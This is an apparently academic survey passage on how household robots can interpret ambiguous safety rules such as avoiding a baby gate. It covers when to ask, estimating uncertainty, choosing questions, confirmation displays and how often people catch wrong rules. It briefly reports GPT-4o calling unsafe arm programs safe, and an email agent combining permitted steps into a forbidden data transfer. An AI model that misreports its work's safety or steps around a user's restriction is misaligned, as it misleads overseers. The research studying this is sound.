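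Keeping away from both gates while waiting for an answer limits where the robot can move. Let $m$ be the penalty per minute for keeping away from the extra gate and $t$ the number of minutes until the parent answers. Asking and keeping away from both gates in the meantime has a total penalty of $c + mt$. The table compares the options for a one-hour cleaning run, using illustrative numbers and assuming the parent takes ten minutes to answer.

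| What the robot does | Stair gate on its main route ($m$ = 0.05) | Stair gate in a corner ($m$ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Guards only the bedroom gate, $p$ = 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Guards only the bedroom gate, $p$ = 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks, and guards both until the answer comes | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Guards both for the whole hour without asking | 3 | 0.3 |

When the stair gate is in a corner, the robot loses least by guarding both without asking, even at a probability of 0.95, where the simple rule would have it act on its best guess. But the lost movement adds up, and after 200 minutes of cleaning the loss is as great as that from asking a question, so a rule that will last for weeks is worth asking about at some point.

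When the stair gate is on the main route and the probability is 0.8, the robot should ask and guard both gates while it waits. This is better than guessing if the parent is likely to answer within 20 minutes. If the penalty for a mistake is 100 instead of 10, asking is still better with a six-hour wait. Standing still until the answer comes is usually worse, because the robot gives up all movement instead of only movement near one gate.

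This policy doesn't protect anyone if the right gate isn't on the robot's list, for instance because the detector found the stair gate and a fireguard but missed the bedroom gate. It also fails when the readings exclude each other. "Stay on your side of the gate" could forbid the bedroom or the hallway, and a robot that enforces both readings isn't allowed in either.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planner built on this cautious default. A simulated robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot treats everything it hasn't been told about as off limits until the user permits a change, which keeps it safe but may force it to take a long detour.

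The robot may then interrupt the user once to ask about a few objects. The software first drops every object that no good plan would touch, such as a box in a far corner. For each question it could ask about the remaining objects, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most the robot's plan could have improved if it had asked something else. It asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. This requires no probabilities, which is useful in a new home where the robot has no basis for estimating them. In the hallway, the method would ask about the extra gate that causes the longest detour and leave the others guarded.

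### When the rules leave no way through

Sometimes the robot can't do its task while enforcing every restriction. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot then asks about one restriction at a time until it has a permitted plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user.

The order of the questions matters. In a household version of their small example, every route to the laundry passes the bedroom gate. After the gate, one route crosses the rug and the other requires moving a toy box. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the parent will allow it past the gate, a 60% chance that the parent will allow it to cross the rug, and a 60% chance that the parent will allow it to move the toy box.

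It is tempting to start with a permission the parent will probably give, such as the rug. That strategy takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the gate takes only 1.7, because a refusal ends the matter at once, while after a yes the robot needs one more question and, in 40% of cases, a second:

$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$$

However, asking permission to override a stated constraint carries its own risk, because a parent in a hurry may say yes to get the laundry and forget why they made the rule. Derner's cost table accounts for this risk by assigning a value of 2 instead of 1 to asking about an unsafe instruction, since the robot may carry it out if the person insists. So the question should mention the rule and make the safe option easy to choose, as in "The laundry is behind the gate you told me to avoid. Shall I leave it?" If nobody answers, the robot should leave the laundry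 where it is.

### How software notices that it is unsure

To decide when and what to ask, the robot needs a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. Language models don't provide one by default, since they can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, the starting point for much of the later work. In KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions and scores each one, and the robot keeps every option above a threshold. The robot acts if one option remains and asks the user to choose if there are more. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" without specifying that they mean the plastic bowl.

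To set the threshold, the developers collect example instructions with known correct actions. They choose a value at which the options kept include the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. The same rate should hold for new instructions if they resemble the examples.

This method lets the designer control how often the robot goes wrong, but it counts all mistakes equally. The same 90% target applies to choosing which cushion to move and which gate to avoid. The designer could set a stricter target for safety rules, but would have to choose it by some other means, such as the expected-loss rule, which gives a target once someone has estimated how bad each mistake would be.

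*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) instead checks how much a language model's answers to the same command disagree. The model gets the command 15 times, each time with different worked examples and with the objects in a different order. Its answers should stay much the same if the command is clear, but for "pick a block" it might answer yellow, red or blue. The software measures how far apart the answers are in meaning and treats the average distance as the uncertainty.

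A command counts as uncertain if its uncertainty score is higher than those of 80% of the clear commands in a reference set, so by design the method flags about one clear command in five. The language model then judges whether the robot could carry out the uncertain command. If so, the model labels the command ambiguous and writes a question; otherwise it labels the command infeasible. The system correctly sorted 71% of commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible with the best of three language models, and 45% with the weakest.

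Distance in meaning can be a misleading measure of uncertainty about safety rules. "Bedroom gate" and "stair gate" are close in meaning, so a model whose answers vary between them could be rated fairly certain, even though the gates may be at opposite ends of the house.

Disagreement may also be a weaker signal in newer models. Derner tested three small models from 2026, each with and without a short reasoning step, and asked each version to classify every instruction ten times. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions. For two of the six versions, a decision rule based only on these votes never carried out a clear instruction, because it had learned to treat even a unanimous vote as unreliable. Changing the prompts, as CLARA does, might produce more disagreement, but Derner didn't test this.

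CATWAY also has the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns the votes and ratings into probabilities, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. On new household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the model chose directly between executing, asking and refusing, and 0.57 when the prompt for that choice also stated the losses.

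CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, even after a scripted user insisted on them. But it immediately carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. It also needs eleven model calls per decision, so a moving robot would take longer to start following a spoken rule. In two kinds of workplace that CATWAY wasn't fitted to, a variant of KnowNo's rule did as well. The tests used only text, with no robot or live users.

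Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address a different weakness in KnowNo, which assumes that the robot can physically do whatever it decides to do. Their system generates several candidate movements for a robot arm, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then picks the descriptions that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several remain, the system asks what the user wants, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and show it how.

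Asking "Which gate do you mean?" is useful if the robot is unsure which gate the person means, but it won't help if the hallway is too narrow for the robot to keep its distance from the gate.

### Asking a second model first

Other recent methods are designed to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold and the robot needs help less often. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions into temporal logic piece by piece and uses a second language model whenever the first is uncertain. The user has to choose only if the two models together still leave several options. Adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

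That is a large saving, but a second model helps with some kinds of doubt much more than others. It can help translate "until" into a formula. But it has no more information than the first model about which gate the parent meant, so if both choose the bedroom gate, their shared answer is still a guess. Samani and Atkeson warn that models with similar training can make similar errors, so their agreement overstates their reliability. In one experiment they review, GPT-4 checked 100 plans for stacking blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

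The questions the user still has to answer are also hard. The user chooses the next piece of a formula, which may be a logical operator, and most parents couldn't make that choice.

### Choosing the question

Once the robot has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. Since at least 2013, roboticists have used *information gain*, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty:

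$$IG(a) = H(C) - H(C \mid a), \qquad H(C) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidate objects, $p_i$ is the probability of each and $a$ is the property the question is about. Suppose the robot has found four things that might be "the gate": the bedroom gate, the stair gate, a playpen in the kitchen and a fireguard in the living room. If all four are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If only the fireguard is black, "Is it white or black?" gains 0.81 bits on average. "Is it upstairs or downstairs?" splits the four evenly and gains 1 bit. "Which room is it in?" gains all 2 bits.

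Information gain gives every confusion equal weight. If the robot is cleaning only upstairs today, it doesn't need to tell the playpen from the fireguard downstairs. For safety rules, it makes more sense to choose the question that most reduces expected loss, which can differ from the one with the highest information gain.

People also have to be able to answer the robot's questions. For *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Printed text and colour generally came out near the top, and material and size near the bottom. Their system asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses this ranking to break ties.

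They compared it with two alternatives on 120 photographed scenes, using instructions such as "bring me a drink". All three used the same vision-language model, and crowdsourced participants answered the questions. "Success" means the model found the right object after one answer, and the ranks run from 1 for the easiest question to 3 for the hardest.

| How the system chose its question | Success | Average rank for ease |
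|---|---|---|
| Model wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chose one feature to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then ease of recall | 88.5% | 1.36 |

People found the questions in the second row easier than those in the first, but their answers led to the right object less often. The study doesn't show how much ease of recall contributed, because no version used information gain alone. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers chose scenes that one good question could resolve and removed any objects the model had failed to detect.

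Even so, the best method led to the wrong object 11.5% of the time. If answers about gates were equally unreliable, asking would have an expected cost of 1 + 1.15 = 2.15 in the earlier example, slightly more than the 2 for acting on the best guess. Guarding both gates without asking would then look better still, provided that the robot loses little freedom of movement.

All the features in that study describe how an object looks, so asking about them can't distinguish two identical gates. The robot should ask about location instead, which a parent can answer without seeing either gate. The question should also allow for more than one answer. A robot that asks "Which cup?" can reasonably assume the person means a single cup, but a parent who says "the baby gate" may well want the robot to avoid every gate in the house. The robot can allow for this without asking an extra question by saying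 "The bedroom gate, the stair gate or both?"

The robot also needs a plan for when the answer doesn't help. Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, built a robot that handles requests like "Bring me that cup". It turns towards the speaker's voice, looks for a pointing gesture and asks at most one question. If it is still unsure, it picks the most probable object. That is sensible for a cup, because the user can send it back, but for a safety rule the robot should keep guarding every object that the answer didn't rule out.

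### Asking about examples instead of rules

A missing end time is harder to ask about than a missing object. Asking "Until when?" works if the parent knows the time, but many household rules depend on events, and people may not have thought through the cases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) has the user judge example behaviours instead.

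Their software starts with a few behaviours that the user has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It lists every temporal-logic formula up to a certain size that fits those labels and takes one of the shortest as its working guess. It then picks another formula from the list, constructs a behaviour that only one of the two allows, and asks the user to label it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. The process ends when every remaining formula allows the same behaviours as the guess.

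In their example, a delivery robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the software's working guess requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The software constructs the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver", which the guess allows, and the user rejects it. The software reached the right rule after 16 labels when it had an early hint in words that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

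For the gate, suppose the parent has said "keep away from the gate, she's asleep". The robot could have three rules in mind, where $n$ means that it is near the gate, $s$ that the child is asleep and $w$ that she is awake. Two short stories are enough to separate them:

| Possible rule | She wakes at 3:00. The robot cleans by the gate at 3:30. | She wakes at 3:00 and falls asleep again at 4:00. The robot cleans by the gate at 4:10. |
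|---|---|---|
| Never go near the gate: $\mathbf{G}\,\neg n$ | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keep away until she wakes: $\neg n\ \mathbf{U}\ w$ | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keep away whenever she is asleep: $\mathbf{G}(s \rightarrow \neg n)$ | Forbidden only during naps, so allowed | Forbidden |

A parent who accepts the first story and rejects the second has chosen the third rule without seeing a formula. Most parents would probably find this easier than checking the difference between $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{U}$.

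Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target rules. When the software compared its guess with every rival, it found the right rule each time, even with millions of candidates. It started with ten labelled behaviours and needed an average of 6.2 more, or 2.5 more when it considered only behaviours that were possible in a particular environment. Correct hints in words reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

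The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the target rule and labelled every behaviour correctly. A real parent will sometimes mislabel one. The software discards every formula that contradicts a label, so a single mistake can permanently remove the right rule. Sixteen labels are also too many for one household rule. A practical version would probably have a language model suggest a few likely rules, as in the table, and use the stories only to choose between them. It should also repeat a question in another form before it replaces a stricter rule with a looser one.

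### Fetching a cup and avoiding a hazard

Most research on clarifying questions is about which object a robot should fetch or move, such as a bowl, block, cup, book or drink. Derner's tests include safety rules, but these are fixed in advance, and the robot's questions are about the task. Feng and colleagues' system can ask for clarification of a spoken safety rule, but they still list vague and ambiguous safety instructions among the open problems.

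Results about fetching may not carry over to hazards. A person who asks for tea and gets coffee notices immediately, but a parent whose robot avoids the wrong gate still sees it avoiding a gate, and may not discover the mistake until the robot wakes the child. The people in fetching studies are also always right about what they want, whereas a parent can be wrong about a hazard. For example, they may tell the robot to ignore the stair gate because they don't know its latch is broken.

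We therefore don't know how often people answer a question about a hazard wrongly, or how long they take to reply when they are busy. These two quantities matter most in choosing between asking and guarding both gates, and a small study in real homes could measure them. Until someone runs one, a designer should assume that answers will be slow and imperfect, which favours guarding every plausible gate whenever the robot can still do its work.

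## Showing the user what the robot understood

A robot that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about mistakes it makes with high confidence. If the detector identifies the fireguard as the baby gate with 99.9% confidence, the robot will protect the fireguard without asking. A confirmation step can catch such errors because the robot shows its interpretation every time. The errors the parent can catch depend on how the robot shows that interpretation.

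### Six ways to show the gate rule

The table lists what a careful parent could find out from each kind of display.

| Display | Wrong rule | Wrong object | Wrong distance | Wrong duration | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | If the parent reads logic | No | If it contains a number | If the parent reads logic | No |
| Sentence | Yes | Rarely | If it gives a number | If it says when the rule ends | No |
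| Object outlined in the camera image | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Region on a map or in augmented reality | Partly | Usually | Yes | No | If it also marks the permitted floor |
| Preview of the motion | If the route tests it | If the route tests it | If the route tests it | Rarely | If the route meets the hazard |
| Consequence of accepting | Yes | If it names the place | If it gives a number | If it gives a time | If the software predicts the harm |

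A formula such as $\mathbf{G}\,(d_{\text{gate}} \ge 1)$ specifies the distance and duration exactly, but "gate" is only a label, which the robot could attach to the wrong object. The sentence "I will always stay one metre away from the baby gate" has the same weakness. A user could spot a misread rule or a missing end time in it, but it reads the same if the robot has attached the words "baby gate" to the fireguard. Outlining the object in the camera image reveals that mistake immediately but little else, because the outline looks the same whether the robot plans to stay away from the gate or slow down beside it.

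A region drawn on the map, or over the live view on a tablet, shows where the rule applies. A parent with no opinion on whether one metre is enough can still see that the robot is allowed to vacuum right outside the bedroom. The region doesn't show how long the rule lasts, so a rule for this afternoon's nap looks the same as a permanent one. The short stories about naps in the previous section make a wrong duration easier to notice.

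A preview shows a simulated robot driving the planned route. If that route never goes near the bedroom, the preview looks the same whether the robot has the right rule or no rule. A statement of consequences, such as "I will vacuum outside the bedroom door at about 2:40", describes the result instead of the rule, so the parent can judge it without knowing how the robot stores its rules. The statement's accuracy depends on how well the software predicts what the robot will do.

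The table describes the errors people could find, but they may overlook even visible ones. In the experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann, the format of the STL rules people saw made no difference to their accuracy.

### Formulas that experts check

The "safety chip" of Yang and colleagues was an early system in which a person confirms each temporal-logic formula before the monitor enforces it. That person has to understand temporal logic. In the experiments, the experts who checked the formulas had also written the English constraints, so they already knew what each formula should mean.

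The check improved task completion as well as safety. On the room-to-room tasks, the agent completed 98% with checked formulas and 76% with unchecked ones, because a mistranslated rule can also block harmless actions. But the experts checked only the wording of the rules. The simulator supplied every object's location, so the agent couldn't apply a correct formula to the wrong gate.

This arrangement suits a factory, where an engineer can approve the rules before the robot starts work. In a home, an installer could do the same for a few standing rules, but not for one that a parent calls out from the hallway.

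### Sentences translated back from the formula

LIMP, a system for a mobile robot with an arm, gives the user sentences to check instead. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced LIMP, and Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes its confirmation dialogue in full. Before the robot moves, the user answers two yes-or-no questions, first whether a list of objects matches what they meant and then whether a sequence of steps in English does. A user who answers no can explain the mistake, and the language model then writes a new formula.

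LIMP translates its formula into English by replacing each logical symbol and robot skill with a fixed phrase. The resulting sentences are clumsy, but they always match the formula. For a trip to fetch the laundry, a sentence might read "I should be near the laundry basket and not be near the baby gate".

The parent can't tell from this sentence how close "near" is. LIMP uses a distance threshold that the developer can set once for everything or leave to the language model. With a single threshold of one metre, the robot stays a metre from the gate, but it also counts as having reached the basket when it is still a metre away.

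The sentence also omits how long the rule lasts. LIMP's planner accepts only formulas that a finite sequence of actions can satisfy, so the robot avoids the gate only until it finishes the trip. A parent who answers yes may think the rule is permanent.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar review step with users on everyday planning problems, without a robot. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, turns them into temporal logic and translates them back into English. This can produce more natural sentences than fixed phrases, but the translation back can also hide errors. If GPT-4 mistranslates "until" into logic and makes the matching mistake on the way back, the user sees the original rule and approves a wrong formula.

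Such errors are easy to miss. In one example rule from the VeriPlan paper, a robot should clean until it has finished or its battery has run out. The printed formula instead has it clean until it has finished or the battery is *not* dead, which is true of a charged robot before it starts.

VeriPlan's users tick the rules they accept, and the software drops the rest. Users then set how strictly each rule applies, from 0 to 100%. A plan that breaks a rule set to 100% is invalid. For lower settings, the software checks each plan against a sample of the rules, and the lower a rule's setting, the less likely the sample is to include it. One participant, planning patient escorts in a hospital, set the rule against patients moving unescorted to 70% to leave room for negotiation.

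A parent could easily take "70% strict" to mean the robot may come a little closer to the gate. In VeriPlan it would mean the software sometimes doesn't check the gate rule at all. For a safety rule, it is better to let the parent change the distance or end time directly.

The study had 12 participants, recruited through university mailing lists. Each tried four versions of the system in two of three scenarios: escorting patients, cooking a dinner and planning a week. One version had every feature, one lacked the sliders, one lacked the rule review, and one was only a language model. After each version, participants rated it on seven-point scales.

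Participants rated the full version above the one without rule review for the quality of its plans (p = 0.001), usefulness (p = 0.009) and satisfaction (p = 0.007). They also rated it above the plain language model on all three. Removing just the sliders significantly affected only the usefulness rating (p = 0.047), and four participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did. No version was significantly easier to use than the full one.

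These ratings are opinions about quality. Lee and colleagues didn't plant wrong rules and count how many people noticed them, so a user who ticked every box without reading could have given the same ratings. The interviews do show that people care about being able to correct a rule. Without the rule review, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the software had the rules wrong and they couldn't fix them.

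### Objects and zones on a map

If a parent tells LIMP to avoid "the baby gate to the left of the bookcase", the list of objects on the screen repeats that description. But LIMP works out "left" as seen from the origin of its map, regardless of where the parent is standing. If the parent faces the other way, the robot can pick the gate on the wrong side of the bookcase, and the list will still look right.

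The 3D map would show this mistake. LIMP marks the objects it has identified, then tests the points around each one. It colours a point red if going there would break the rule and yellow if going there would complete the next step. The user can inspect the map but can't correct it interactively, even though Quartey names misidentified objects as the main source of error in this part of the system. A parent who saw the fireguard in red would have to reword the instruction and hope the detector picked out a different object.

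LIMP's tests suggest that users need to check more than the order of the steps. On 39 instructions that gave both an order of steps and descriptions of where things were, the robot's first interpretation had the order right in 92% of cases, but only 79% of its plans met every requirement. In at least 13% of cases, a user who checked only the order would have approved a plan that failed.

Some robot vacuum apps already propose keep-out zones on a map. According to iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?*, the company's app alerts the owner when the robot may get stuck several times in the same area and recommends a zone there. The zone is a rectangle, and it applies whether the owner starts the robot from the phone, by voice or with the button.

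The app suggests a zone when the robot has difficulty somewhere. If a vacuum passes the baby gate every afternoon without getting stuck, nothing prompts the app to suggest a zone there, even if the noise often wakes the child.

iRobot's *What is Clean by Object?* describes a fuller exchange, though for areas the robot *should* clean. The app suggests a zone around an object it has detected, such as a couch. The owner can accept it, change its name, size or position, or reject it and say why. The same steps would suit a keep-out zone around a gate, because the owner can fix a wrong distance on the spot without rejecting the whole proposal.

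Other manufacturers divide the work between owner and robot differently. Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall* advises owners to draw a no-go zone themselves where the vacuum keeps getting stuck. The product listing in the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Flow 2*, by contrast, describes a vacuum that maps "baby zones" and adjusts its cleaning settings automatically. If it mistakes the dog's bed for a cot, the parent may find out only from how the robot behaves.

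### Previews and automatic critics

A motion preview can overwhelm a user who doesn't know what to look for. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) adds programs called critics that point out problems in the motion. The user describes a task in words, and GPT-4o writes a program for a robot arm. Five critics then check the resulting motion for collisions, excessive speed, use of too much space, gaps that could trap a hand, and "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point.

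Each critic returns an OK, a warning or an error, with an explanation. A "Fix" button sends the explanation back to the language model, which rewrites the program. The user can then watch the new version in simulation before running it on the arm.

A comparison without users shows why the critics check the motion as well as the program. When GPT-4o had the same rules in its instructions, its output often described the program as safe even though the arm still moved too fast or hit something. These programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 for safety and performance, compared with 7.7 when the critics checked the motion. The same caution applies to a robot's statement that it "will keep away from the gate" if the model that wrote the plan also wrote the statement.

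In the user study, 18 people aged 19 to 68 had ten minutes to program the arm for each of three tasks. Only some of them had the critics. Average scores on a recycling task were 6.8 with the critics and 5.6 without, and on a sorting task they were 6.7 and 5.4. On the hardest task, preparing breakfast, they were 5.6 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

The score came from the same five critics that one group could consult, so it mostly shows that people with access to the warnings cleared more of them. It doesn't show that they would have noticed a hazard that no critic covers. The critics still need to be checked against the judgement of robotics experts.

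Participants chose which critics to switch on, and one ignored joint speed because they assumed the arm would work behind a barrier. Another admitted to clicking "Fix" without studying the warning. Some fixes were too cautious, and one participant's robot arm got stuck avoiding an object it could have passed over. Automatic warnings can draw attention to a problem, but a button that clears them gives people a reason not to study them.

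A critic for the baby gate would need the parent's rule, including the distance and the nap, and a model of the room that includes the gate. The RoboCritics simulation loads its objects from a file prepared in advance, so neither the preview nor the critics can warn about a collision with anything missing from that file.

### The consequence of saying yes

Suppose the robot asks to reduce the buffer around the gate from one metre to 50 centimetres so it can finish the hallway. The request sounds minor, but the parent might answer differently if the screen showed: "You told me to stay away from the baby gate because she's asleep. With the smaller buffer, I would vacuum outside her door from 2:40 to 2:50."

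*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) proposed this kind of display for software agents that handle email, documents and purchases. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary approval request doesn't reveal the problem.

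One interface quotes the user's original restriction, then shows the robot's exact action and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. It links each claim to the recorded events that support it. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to decide whether it breaks the restriction.

In a test, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

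| What the reviewer saw | Approved unsafe requests | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, and the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower when those facts were organised (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). A benefit from organising the facts is therefore plausible but uncertain. There was no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

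The people with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as those with the simplest display. They also knew they were reviewing requests for a study, whereas a parent will often be doing something else at the same time.

The display depends on software that works out the consequences. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The reviewer won't see any violation it misses. For violations that built up over several steps, detection fell from 86% to 64% when the software had only a partial record of events. A household robot nearly always has a partial record, because it can't see most of the house at any moment. For example, it may have an exact plan for where it will vacuum at 2:40 but no record that the child has gone to bed early.

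### Making a missing rule visible

A parent reviewing a list of the robot's constraints checks whether each entry is right. If the entries are "stay one metre from the baby gate" and "keep off the rug", the parent approves both. The stairs aren't on the list, so the parent has to remember them unprompted.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the failure set the parent intends, meaning the states they want to forbid, and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ the failure set the robot shows. If the robot forbids too much, the parent can see the surplus $\hat{\mathcal{F}} \setminus \mathcal{F}$ on the screen and object to it. But if it forbids too little, the missing part $\mathcal{F} \setminus \hat{\mathcal{F}}$ looks like any other part of the floor where the robot may drive.

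Lists may still help people remember what they left out. Five of VeriPlan's 12 participants said that seeing their request as a set of rules helped them organise their thoughts and check that they had included everything. Showing the parent's original words beside the list should also help when the software has dropped part of an instruction. If the parent said "stay away from the gate and the stairs" and the list contains only the gate, the parent can compare the two and see that the stairs are missing. This comparison doesn't help if the parent never mentioned the stairs.

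In that case, the display has to show something in place of the missing rule. A map can colour the floor where the robot is allowed to go, so the top of the stairs appears in the same green as the rest of the landing. A list can cover every object the robot has detected, with entries such as "Stairs: no rule". When the parent first sets up the robot, a preview of one full cleaning run would show it driving along the edge of the top step.

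The robot can also propose the missing rules itself, but the parent would then have to reject unnecessary ones, like those Brunke and colleagues' robot arm generated. A short list of rules about serious hazards, such as stairs, heat and water, would probably get more attention than a complete one. Fixed critics like those in RoboCritics similarly check for trapped hands even if no user thinks of that danger.

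All these methods fail if the robot hasn't detected the stairs. Quartey argues that a robot should distinguish between not having observed something and having evidence that it isn't there, and suggests testing robots on tasks that deliberately leave out a relevant object. Hossain and colleagues' software similarly reports "unknown" separately from "allowed". On the parent's map, the robot could leave uninspected floor grey instead of green and stay off it until someone has checked it. A grey patch at the end of the landing would prompt the parent to think about what is there.

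## How often people catch a wrong constraint

A grey patch at the end of the landing helps only if the parent notices and acts on it. Designers therefore need to know the *catch rate*, the share of wrong constraints or actions that people reject when a system asks for their approval. A confirmation step is a strong safeguard if the catch rate is 90%, but at 10% it adds a step for the user and little protection.

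Researchers have rarely measured how often people catch a wrong robot safety rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic rules interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors. None of the studies below showed owners a deliberately wrong rule on a household robot's screen and counted how many rejected it. The closest evidence comes from people who judged safety rules for a simulated agent, and the largest study did not involve a robot.

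### Judging rules for a simulated agent

Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 adults to check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each person saw 30 combinations of a starting map and a set of STL rules. For each one, they chose whether the rules were valid, meaning every route they allowed would win the game, whether no route could satisfy them, or whether some permitted route would lose.

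People answered correctly 45% of the time. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so they understood something. But half of the rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50% without catching any of the invalid ones.

People tended to err by approving rules. They usually judged valid rules correctly but misjudged most rules that let the blue team lose. In some of those wrong answers, people still rejected the rule because they mistakenly thought no route could satisfy it, so they approved fewer unsafe rules than they misjudged.

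Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found one winning route. A parent could easily do the same, picturing only the robot cleaning the hallway at a proper distance from the gate. That shows the rule permits good behaviour, but the parent needs to know whether it also permits bad behaviour.

The participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher but were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Asking people whether they are sure would therefore do little to help a robot detect their mistakes.

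The game differs from a home in several ways. Everyone was new to the task, a correct answer earned only 67 cents plus a chance at a bonus, and the rules were 17 to 49 symbols long. A household rule like "Stay a metre from the gate" is much simpler, although rule length had no significant effect on accuracy within the range tested.

The same laboratory tried to improve the result in a follow-up, also called *STL* (2024). Hurley, Paleja and colleagues gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw example routes before they answered. They needed three permitted routes that won to call a rule valid, or one permitted route that lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rule.

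Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing and 67% with drawing and feedback, and these differences could be due to chance. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. When no software checked the drawn routes, 34% of them broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. This time people did about equally well on valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve rules may depend on how the question is asked.

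One participant imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and looked for a way the rule would let it. This is the right approach, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases instead and show them to the reviewer. For the gate, the software would show the worst thing the rule allows, such as the robot with its motor running exactly one metre from the bedroom door at two in the afternoon.

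### Misreading "always" and "until"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of linear temporal logic (LTL) people get wrong. The project began at a roboticist's talk, where two of them noticed a mistake in the short introduction to LTL that the speaker and the rest of the audience missed.

In one study, two groups of students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) before translated between LTL formulas and English. When they put formulas into English, which is what people do when they check a robot's formula, the two groups of students got 23% and 24% of answers wrong, and the researchers 15%. When they wrote formulas from English sentences, the error rates were 47% for both groups of students and 28% for the researchers.

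Two of the common errors would matter at the gate. The first is leaving out "always". The formula $s \rightarrow \neg n$ seems to mean "if she is asleep, don't go near", but without $\mathbf{G}$ in front it applies only to the first moment of the run. If the child is awake when the robot starts and falls asleep ten minutes later, the formula doesn't restrict the robot.

The second concerns "until". In LTL, $\neg n\ \mathbf{U}\ w$ requires the robot to keep away until the child wakes, and also requires her to wake. If she is still asleep when the run ends, the run violates the formula even though the robot kept away throughout. Half of the students in one group missed the requirement that she wake, as did nine of the 11 in another.

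*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found, however, that people with no training in logic read and wrote temporal-logic queries well. Each query described a start, an end and a condition in between, and the tool returned matching video clips of an agent. Approving a safety rule is harder than using such a query, because a person has to think of every behaviour the rule permits rather than just recognise the behaviour the query describes. People may therefore have less trouble with the symbols than with searching for exceptions.

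### Judging examples instead of rules

If that is right, people should do better when software does the searching. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the LTL study, tested this idea with a tool called PICK. A language model proposes several formal versions of a request, and the software generates concrete examples on which those versions disagree. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK drops a version after two votes against it.

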